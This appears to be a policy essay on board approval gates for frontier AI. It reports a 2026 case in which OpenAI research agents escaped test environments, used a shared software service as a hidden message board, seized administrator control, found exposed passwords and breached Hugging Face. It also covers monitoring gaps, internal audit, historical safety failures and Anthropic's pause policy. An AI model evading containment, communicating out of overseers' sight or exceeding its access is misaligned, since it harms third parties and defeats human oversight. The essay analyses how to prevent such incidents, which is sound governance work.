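OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best available test of whether earlier gates are practical, because the company has published dates for many of its decisions. In May and June it began training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one of them, Internal Model 1, later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. The dates below come mainly from that post and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

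| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Exchanged messages through a shared software service during training, then used it to reach the internet | One team noticed in late May, but agents were still using the message board a month later |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the service during a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
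| 4 to 6 July | Crashed the service through heavy use | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about |
| 7 July | Had no running cybersecurity evaluations until the restart | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Got out again, found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16 July | Were still moving through OpenAI's own network | Contacted Hugging Face, which had just disclosed an attack, without knowing that its own agents were responsible |
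| 19 July | Gained administrator control of a research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 and 21 July | | Connected its agents with the attack, then said so publicly |

OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords that had turned up in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

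Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, in a separate test, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator. A careful review of that model alone could have missed the danger, which lay in the environment where it was about to work. An approval therefore has to cover a particular model in a particular environment.

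The evidence about May and June is weaker than the evidence about the attack. OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has only OpenAI's account of the earlier decisions, though the company concedes that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

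### Where a gate would have applied

A gate at release would not have covered Internal Model 1. A gate before internal deployment might not have covered it either, because OpenAI could have argued that a model under evaluation was not yet in use.

The training runs started at a definite moment in May. Many of the training environments nominally had no internet access, and agents were supposed to work separately. But OpenAI had given them a shared password for installing software, and they used it to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw. A reviewer could have asked what the agents could write to and who else could read it. A good security engineer might have thought of that beforehand, but a director probably wouldn't have, so board approval at this point would have depended on the specialists who prepared the board's papers.

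Late May was a better opportunity to intervene. If the approval had lapsed as soon as an agent got past a network restriction, as proposed for M, the affected training would have stopped until somebody approved it again. This would have mattered because the models were still learning. In a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in its evaluations.

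An approval can lapse this way only if somebody recognises the event and reports it. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it or understand its importance. A rule that unauthorised internet access ends the approval would have needed an equally clear rule about whom to tell.

Approval could also have been required before the cybersecurity evaluations, since OpenAI decided beforehand to turn off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Without knowing about any weakness in the network, an approver could have insisted on removing the apparently impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

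The alert on 27 June is a harder case for a committee. It arrived on a Saturday, and the on-call staff had to decide whether to interrupt a run already under way. Directors could not sensibly have made that decision themselves, but they could have set the default in advance. As things stood, the run continued unless somebody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the opposite default, the run would have stopped when agents took over a shared service, and the staff would have needed permission to continue.

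The restart on 7 July is the clearest example of a moment in this work that could be gated. The evaluations had stopped, the company had just made repairs, and somebody had to decide to restart them. Waiting another week would have delayed some test results, but agents regained access to the internet the next day.

A gate there might still have failed. The staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, so an approver who read only an account of the repairs could reasonably have said yes. The approver might have decided differently if the paper had also included the observations from May, the alert from June, and an attempt by the same model to break out of the repaired environment. So a gate was possible on 7 July, but there is much less reason to believe that a particular committee would have refused.

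### Could monitoring do the job instead?

OpenAI's monitors for reading a model's written reasoning did not run on these evaluations, as Not For Private Gain points out. The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It had not monitored every training or testing job in which models used tools.

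OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a real escape that September, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These results support giving engineers the power to stop a run quickly, since 30 hours would have been plenty of time to use it.

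The replay was an easier test than a new attack would be, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and had improved a monitor's ability to recognise that kind of behaviour. The September alert is better evidence, but it went off after the model had reached the live internet, and a faster attack might do its damage in the minutes before an alert. Monitoring also has to be switched on for each job, which somebody can check before the job starts. In July, that check might have helped OpenAI more than a long discussion of the model's abilities.

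### The gates companies have described since

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use internet tools. It then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security. Many were still waiting in mid-August for their environments to be upgraded. A leading company can therefore review jobs one at a time, though OpenAI described significant costs and delays. Most of the burden came from bringing existing work up to a new standard all at once, and checking new jobs as they arose would presumably be less burdensome.

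In October OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without access to the live internet, with agents practising on stored copies of web pages instead. This will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI didn't explain what those improvements would look like. The decision still creates an obvious future gate, because at a specific moment someone will propose reconnecting a training environment, and that person could be required to get consent first.

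OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. During internal deployment, employees can give the model more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. A model trained under these rules would probably first get access to the live internet when it moved from research to internal use. OpenAI has thus separated the two stages in practice, although the boundary between them may be unclear in theory.

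The post is less clear about who enforces the line. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" means the review might not happen, and a review "with" the group doesn't require its agreement. Managers could decide that M was ready for staff to use, discuss the decision with the group, and report it to the committee afterwards without contradicting that wording. OpenAI has therefore described a gate before internal use without giving its board a clear veto there.

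OpenAI may have used a rougher version of this process earlier in the year. Agentpedia (2026), a reference site that is weak evidence on its own, reports that OpenAI paused limited internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures in internal use. The company reportedly replayed a small set of internal work environments and added tests and monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. If the account is right, restoring access was, like the restart on 7 July, a decision that could have waited for consent.

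Internal use can also produce evidence that no earlier test provides. Mowshowitz thinks a properly monitored pilot inside a company is valuable for finding misalignment. Because some of the evidence comes from employees using the model, an approver can't have all of it before the first employee logs in. A company could address this with a light review before a small pilot and a more demanding one before wide use. Thirty people might use M for a month without giving it passwords or live internet access, and the approver would see that month's records before deciding whether three thousand could use it.

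Outsiders will soon get a limited view of how internal use works at OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months, and that one of its two public reports will cover internal deployment. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read internal Slack. This seriously limits what they can learn about internal use, since a message such as "I've given it access to the repository" may be the only record that a model's permissions have changed.

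### OpenAI's two frameworks

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use. The narrower Frontier Governance Framework covers them only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. This difference matters for Internal Model 1. Because OpenAI never deployed it externally, the narrower framework would have applied only if the model fell within that exception. An escape from a test environment sounds like getting around oversight, but the framework doesn't specify which cases count. The framework also concerns severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in of this size posed no such risk. OpenAI's broader promises about internal models are in the Preparedness Framework, which California would find harder to enforce.

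Under the narrower framework, models covered by the EU's AI Act need a new risk assessment if OpenAI has reason to believe that the old one no longer holds. OpenAI gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. The result is an updated report, and work doesn't have to stop in the meantime. But a company that can recognise when these changes require an updated report can also ask for approval at those points.

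### Which changes should count as a new step

A workable rule would list the changes that send M back for approval. The entries below are suggestions based on the incidents and policies above, but their limits are invented.

| Change | Possible rule for M | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More users | Review at each tenfold increase | More people come to depend on M, and more of them can give it access |
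| New tools or permissions | Review before M can write to any shared system or use a new set of passwords | OpenAI's agents turned a shared software service into a message board |
| Internet access | Review before any live connection | A mistake can reach other people's systems |
| Longer unattended work | Review at each fourfold increase in the time M may work without a person checking | Agents that reasoned for a very long time drove most of the July attack |
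| Weaker safeguards | Review before any test that turns them off | OpenAI had reduced safeguards in the July evaluations |
| A changed model | Review if a new checkpoint is notably more capable | The old tests describe an earlier M |
| Restart after an incident | Review before work resumes | The July evaluations resumed a day before the agents escaped again |

The time limit matters because a model that works through a weekend before a person looks at the result can try hundreds of approaches, and may become more reckless as the ordinary ones fail. It has little opportunity to pursue a bad plan if a person checks its work after ten minutes. OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into a task. A thousand agents can do a great deal in one hour, so a company that runs many copies of M would also need a limit on their total work.

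These rules would require reviews less often than daily. Suppose M starts with 30 users and permission to work alone for one hour. Growing to 300 users and then 3,000 would take two reviews. Extending its unattended work to 4, 16 and 64 hours would take three more. Giving M write access to the company's code and a live internet connection would add another two, for a total of seven, not counting reviews triggered by incidents or new checkpoints. Over six months, that is a little more than one a month, and managers could combine changes in one request.

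A board committee does not need to decide all seven. It could decide only on the internet connection, the move to 3,000 users and any restart after a serious incident, and let a named executive approve the rest. As with compute, the company should measure each change against the last approved state, so that a series of small increases still triggers a review.

Software could enforce much of this. If M's permission to run without supervision expired after four hours, an engineer who wanted sixteen hours would have to request them, and the software could refuse until someone recorded an approval. That is easier to enforce than a policy that relies on busy researchers to remember when a pilot has become a deployment.

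But the permissions on a list may differ from what a model can actually reach. By Mowshowitz's count, models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Nobody had decided to grant that access, so no request could have triggered a review. Before a step for M is approved, someone outside the project should therefore test what M can reach from its actual environment and compare the result with the list.

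## Whether directors are told enough to judge

The directors who must approve M's next step see almost none of the work themselves, so a test of what M can reach can't inform their decision unless the engineers who ran it pass on the result. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. Requiring board approval forces managers to send directors some information before work proceeds, but managers usually still choose what to send.

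### The objection before Challenger's launch

Before NASA approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three levels of NASA management reviewed the certificates. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the joint's recent problems or the opposition to the launch from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters.

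Information about earlier O-ring damage could have reached NASA's senior managers in several ways, but it did not. In July 1985, after an O-ring failed on one flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, nor his superior Jesse Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich's office reviewed every flight anomaly, but Mulloy's project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick and did not mention the problem.

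The engineers' objection had less than a day to travel. The times below are those of the American east coast.

| 27 and 28 January 1986 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers meet after hearing that the launch site will be unusually cold |
| 5:45 pm | Thiokol raises its concern with Marshall. A Marshall manager suggests telling Aldrich, but Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decides not to |
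| 8:45 pm | Thiokol recommends against launching if the O-rings are colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers dispute its reasoning |
| 10:30 pm | Thiokol's staff confer privately for half an hour, and four managers reverse the recommendation |
| About 11:30 pm | Mulloy and Reinartz telephone Aldrich about the ships that will recover the boosters. They do not mention the dispute over the O-rings |
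| 5:00 am | Marshall's director, who is outside the launch chain, hears that Thiokol had a concern and that it has been resolved |
| 9:00 am | Senior managers meet and discuss ice on the launch pad, but apparently not the O-rings |

During the private meeting, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly had admitted earlier in the evening that he couldn't put a number on the danger. Lund later testified that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, although they normally had to prove that it was ready to fly.

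Thiokol then faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. From then on, managers could accurately report that the contractor supported the launch. Mulloy defended not telling Aldrich about the dispute by saying that managers at his level had settled the question and that the launch broke no formal temperature rule. But the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation. His testimony may reflect hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead.

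A director who had received only Thiokol's fax would have approved the launch too. So if specialists first oppose M's reinforcement learning run and then support it, the committee needs both versions of their advice and an explanation of what changed. It should also ask the specialists individually, because silence on a conference call is poor evidence of agreement, especially after their managers have overruled them.

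After the decision, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept pressing Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay. They told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass his views on as advice. He had no established way to reach Aldrich without them.

### The injury figures at Texas City

After the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP set up an outside panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. A committee of BP's board had been receiving annual reports on safety, but the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that these reports had not given the company an accurate view of the danger.

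BP relied mainly on injury rates, which count accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions. Those rates had improved, and BP took this as a sign that it was also controlling leaks, fires and explosions. But a refinery can prevent falls by enforcing ladder rules while leaving its pressure valves uninspected. It can also go years without a major explosion while its equipment deteriorates, because such explosions are so rare. The panel concluded that the injury rates had given BP a false sense of confidence.

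An AI company could make the same mistake with the share of harmful requests that its chatbot refuses. That share might rise from 98 to 99.5 percent while the networks around its training runs became less secure. A director who saw only the refusal rate would think safety was improving.

BP also combined its figures as it passed them up, so those that formally reached the division running refining and marketing no longer showed each refinery separately. Suppose M's developer has 50 training environments and makes 20 security checks on each. If 49 environments pass every check and M's fails half, the board would see a 99 percent pass rate (990 of 1,000 checks), even though the environment with the most capable model is badly exposed.

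The board's information came from management. The panel described "a substantial gulf" between BP's actual safety performance and the company's perception of it. BP's audits focused more on whether safety systems existed and met legal requirements than on whether they worked. Auditors repeatedly found some of the same faults, which suggests managers had not dealt with the causes. The panel also thought BP's system probably led staff to underreport accidents and near misses.

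The panel criticised the board for not making sure that managers had an effective safety system. It had no mandate to find the causes of the explosion or assign blame, so its report doesn't establish that better-informed directors would have prevented the deaths. It recommended that executives and directors track measures that included both past accidents and early warnings, such as overdue inspections. It also wanted an independent monitor to report to the board every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident itself, asked BP to appoint a director who understood this kind of industrial safety.

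### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors lacked even the committee and the regular reports that BP's directors had. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

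People inside Boeing had seen signs of the danger years earlier. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and a Delaware judge described how the board oversaw safety in a 2021 ruling, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on finance. The board had no regular time for discussing safety, and managers had no standing duty to report on it. Complaints from employees went to groups of managers who did not pass them to the directors. The directors first held a call about the first crash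 more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the shareholders' detailed allegations were true. The two sides then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no trial tested the evidence. The ruling is therefore a more reliable guide to what a board must do than to what each Boeing director knew.

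### The duty of oversight in Delaware

The Boeing ruling applied a duty that Delaware's Supreme Court had explained two years earlier in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people had died. A shareholder argued that the directors had failed to oversee food safety. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court allowed it to go ahead.

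Directors can break this duty in two ways. They may make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, or have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so the court called food safety "mission critical", and the directors needed a way of monitoring it themselves. According to the complaint, they had no committee for food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes didn't mention them.

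Blue Bell argued that its managers had safety manuals, government inspectors visited its plants, and executives told the board about operations in general. The court did not accept these arrangements as a board-level system for monitoring safety. The Boeing judge likewise did not count occasional safety updates, given when managers chose, as such a system. An AI company's board would therefore take a legal risk if it heard about containment failures only when the chief executive thought them worth mentioning.

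But the law requires much less of directors than a useful approval gate would. Directors don't have to approve individual steps, understand the technology or succeed in preventing harm. They can choose almost any reasonable reporting system, and a poor one can satisfy the duty if they set it up in good faith. A board with BP's committee and annual reports would probably have met the requirement to have a system, even though the reports gave the company a false picture.

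These cases are also hard to win, because a shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Courts have applied the duty more readily to breaches of law than to misjudged business risks. Laws such as California's SB 53 may therefore strengthen the duty for AI companies by turning some failures to manage catastrophic risk into breaches of law. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings upwards. An executive in Reinartz's position who kept a serious dispute at his own level might breach that duty.

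### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Several executives, including Sam Altman, were also directors and knew about the launch, so her complaint concerns the outside directors, whose job was to supervise those executives.

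Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal and return, defended the company's handling of the launch. They pointed out that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and that OpenAI released it as a research project. If managers expected little interest, they may have honestly believed there was nothing to report. But ChatGPT then set off a race across the industry. A rule requiring managers to tell directors about every new public product before release would have covered ChatGPT without anyone having to predict its success.

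OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed planned uses of OpenAI's models. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without first getting the required approval from the joint board. Hagey reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and said the joint board had approved the test afterwards.

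These accounts come largely from people on one side of a bitter conflict. Schuett advises caution about reports that Altman withheld information or lied to directors, and doubts that anyone can say what better auditing would have changed. A law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI found that trust between him and the earlier board had broken down. It concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, but OpenAI published only a summary of its findings.

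Directors can correct the weakness without settling whether Altman misled them or misremembered. If the joint safety board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they could have seen that two approvals were missing without asking Altman. The same would work for M. When an internal group approves or refuses a test, the committee should receive the group's own record.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can see

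Since then OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee considerable power over releases, but the committee's resources are much harder to establish. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the committee's members all served part-time, and found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give grants and run its general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September.

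OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware require the company to provide, at no cost, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. The contract for this support isn't public, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about, such as company employees who prepare its papers. But staff who work for the company's managers would not give the committee an independent view of those managers.

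Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a grantmaking organisation and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". His answer suggests that the committee depends on the company for most of its technical knowledge. It doesn't prove that he had forgotten the committee's duty of oversight, since the question was about research.

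The public doesn't know what the committee heard about the agents' escapes before the attack on Hugging Face in July, or what it asked for if it was told. Its power to order safeguards was of no use if nobody told it about the May message board, the June alert or the restart on 7 July. The failure may also have begun below the committee, since leaders who had missed the significance of the message board could not have explained it to the directors.

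Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards may hear more about the company's plans than a separate committee would, but they hear it from the same executives. The committee chair has a right to see what the company's directors receive, which protects him if managers tell the company's board something and leave him out, but helps much less if they tell neither board.

### An auditor who works for the board

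One remedy is an internal audit team that checks the company's controls on the board's behalf. Banks and most listed companies already have one. In the arrangement Schuett describes, a chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells them how far they can trust that account. For example, if M's developers also tested it for dangerous abilities, auditors could attend the meeting where the developers interpreted the results, and report any sign that the developers had explained away a bad one.

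*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audit work into three levels. The checks in the table apply this scheme to M.

| Level of audit | What auditors could check for M | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests of M's abilities match its behaviour | Findings go out of date quickly, and few people can do the work |
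| The surrounding systems | Whether access limits, logs and alerts work in live use | Auditors don't learn how dangerous M itself is |
| Governance | Whether the right people approved the run, with the right information | The procedure can look sound while the technical controls fail |

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the last weakness with the credit-reporting company Equifax. It had written procedures and a risk register, but did not fix a known software flaw that intruders exploited in 2017. An auditor who examined only its paperwork could have been satisfied. For M's reinforcement learning run, an audit of the surrounding systems would probably help directors most, because it could reveal a shared password or a monitor that nobody had switched on.

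Companies can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can handle secrets more safely, but people outside the company may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, but knows less about the work and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The most sensitive material could then stay with the internal team. If engineers join that team, they should not immediately audit controls they helped to build.

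Timing seriously limits what audits can tell directors. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues describe a faster review for sudden problems that gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. M's run lasts six weeks, so even a review that began on the first day might not finish until after the run. Auditors could check the training environment beforehand and find out afterwards whether engineers had followed the approved plan, but directors would need another source of information during the run.

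Schuett concedes that auditing slows companies down. He thinks auditors might have found flaws in OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4 that would have delayed its release by weeks or months. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

OpenAI would also have to decide which board its auditors report to. They would normally report to the audit committee of the company's board, whose members OpenAI has not made public, but the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. If the auditors did not report to both committees, a finding about M's containment might never reach the people who can halt its release. This choice is pressing because signatories of the White House Accord promised that internal and external auditors would report to an independent board committee.

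### Evaluators, dissenting staff and the committee's own engineers

Outside evaluators can give directors a second opinion, but its value depends on who sets the evaluators' questions and what they are allowed to see. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Such a review can expose weak reasoning but is less likely to catch a false answer. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had hired the outside investigators after the attack on Hugging Face, it could have asked them about May and June as well as the week in July that the company chose.

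Directors could also hear directly from employees who disagree with a decision. Schuett suggests sending such complaints to internal auditors, because they do not answer to senior management but can handle confidential material. Under a stricter rule for M, any member of the safety or security team who opposed a step could send one page straight to the committee, which would have to read it before approving the step. That rule would have suited Boisjoly and McDonald, who had a specific concern and had already failed to persuade their managers.

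It would have helped less at OpenAI in May 2026. The team that noticed agents exchanging messages does not seem to have realised how serious this was, so it had no obvious reason to contact a director. People may also stay silent because they fear for their jobs, even when the rules protect them. And if employees sent the committee every technical disagreement, its members would soon stop reading carefully.

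The committee could deal with more of this material if it had its own engineers. Two or three people who worked for the nonprofit could read incident reports, question the company's specialists and attend tests of M's training environment. Cost would not be an obstacle, since Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. It would be harder to find engineers who know the systems well and don't expect their next job to come from the managers they are checking. The committee's staff could also become another filter between the work and the directors, so members would still need to read some original reports.

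Such a team would be most useful if it could choose its own evidence. If M's developer recorded 200 security alerts a month and the committee's engineers read 20 at random, they would have only a 10 percent chance of seeing any particular alert, such as the one on 27 June. So they should read every alert in which a model gets past a restriction, and sample the rest to check whether managers are classifying them correctly. At NASA, such a sample might have shown that the booster project was not counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

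## Whether a refusal holds against competitors and investors

Suppose the directors have good information about M and delay its reinforcement learning run by six weeks. A competitor could use that time to overtake the company, and the refusal might then leave the public no safer. The company's staff and investors could also press the directors to give in.

### Two companies that would both rather wait

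In this invented example, M's developer and one rival have both found weaknesses in their training environments that would take six weeks to repair. If they launch their next models at the same time, each will earn $10 billion. If only one waits to make the repairs, the other launches first and takes $4 billion of business from it. A company that trains without the repairs has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion, an average loss of $2 billion. The table shows what M's developer can expect to earn.

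| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| M's developer waits | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| M's developer goes ahead | $12 billion | $8 billion |

M's developer earns $2 billion more by going ahead, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both go ahead and earn $8 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging promises doesn't solve it because each company gains by breaking its promise. Many people want a binding law for this reason.

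Waiting alone pays if the company's own average loss from an accident is larger than the business it would lose by waiting. If an accident would cost M's developer $50 billion, the average loss is $5 billion, and the company should wait even if its rival doesn't. A clear lead makes waiting cheaper. If the rival is a year behind, a six-week delay might cost only $1 billion. A shorter delay also costs less. If the lost business grows evenly with time, two weeks would cost about $1.3 billion, less than the $2 billion the company saves by avoiding the accident, but this only works if engineers can finish the repairs in that time.

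These figures leave out harm to other people. If the same accident also cost outsiders $60 billion, the average total loss from going ahead would be $8 billion, twice the business that M's developer would lose by waiting. Directors who may consider only the company's mission, as at OpenAI, would then have a strong reason to refuse. But they would also have to consider whether a careless rival could become the first to automate AI research, in which case the public could lose more from the refusal than it gained. That fear is reasonable if the delay is a year, but much less so if it is two weeks. Waiting also prevents the company's own training accidents, whatever its rival does.

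The problem is easier to solve if a company loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. Suppose a company that waits alone loses $6 billion, a company that goes ahead alone gains only $2 billion, and the average accident loss is $4 billion. If the rival waits, M's developer earns $10 billion by waiting and $8 billion by going ahead. If the rival goes ahead, M's developer earns $4 billion by waiting and $6 billion by going ahead. Each company would wait if it knew the other was waiting, so inspectors who could confirm this might be enough, without penalties.

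### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to delay training or release if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February it replaced this promise with a list of plans it expects to carry out regardless of its competitors and a list of stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

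Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, gave further reasons in a personal capacity. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable future models from theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought such models could well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work to a similar effect.

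He also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgment of risk. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, its staff were under pressure to find that the model hadn't, or that the safeguards were good enough. He wanted employees to be able to report a high risk without triggering a consequence that nobody at the company considered sensible.

Karnofsky had once expected tests to reveal a fairly clear point at which models became dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that its models gave little help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused then would have trouble persuading governments to act. Karnofsky expected the company to look alarmist and its competitors to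 find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He did not rule out a lone pause in future, but he doubted that anyone could specify in advance when one would be right.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. Others said people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. They accepted that a new policy would need revision, but they had expected Anthropic to change its tests and safeguards and keep the commitment to stop. Some also objected that a developer is no longer careful if it matches the speed of careless competitors.

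Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had never seen a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies. Early proposals for these policies included escape clauses for a company whose competitors rushed ahead. He did regret that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a commitment to act alone. The critics are more convincing about what the public could reasonably have understood, because employees repeated the promise in conversation while the escape clause was in a footnote. Karnofsky's argument about distorted risk assessments is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any rule that stops work automatically when a test gives a bad result.

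The episode also weakens the case for relying on a board. Anthropic's rules require directors to approve changes to the policy, so the board presumably agreed to drop the promise. A refusal based on a company's own policy lasts only as long as the directors keep it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

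In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to build one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until, as far as it can tell, its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

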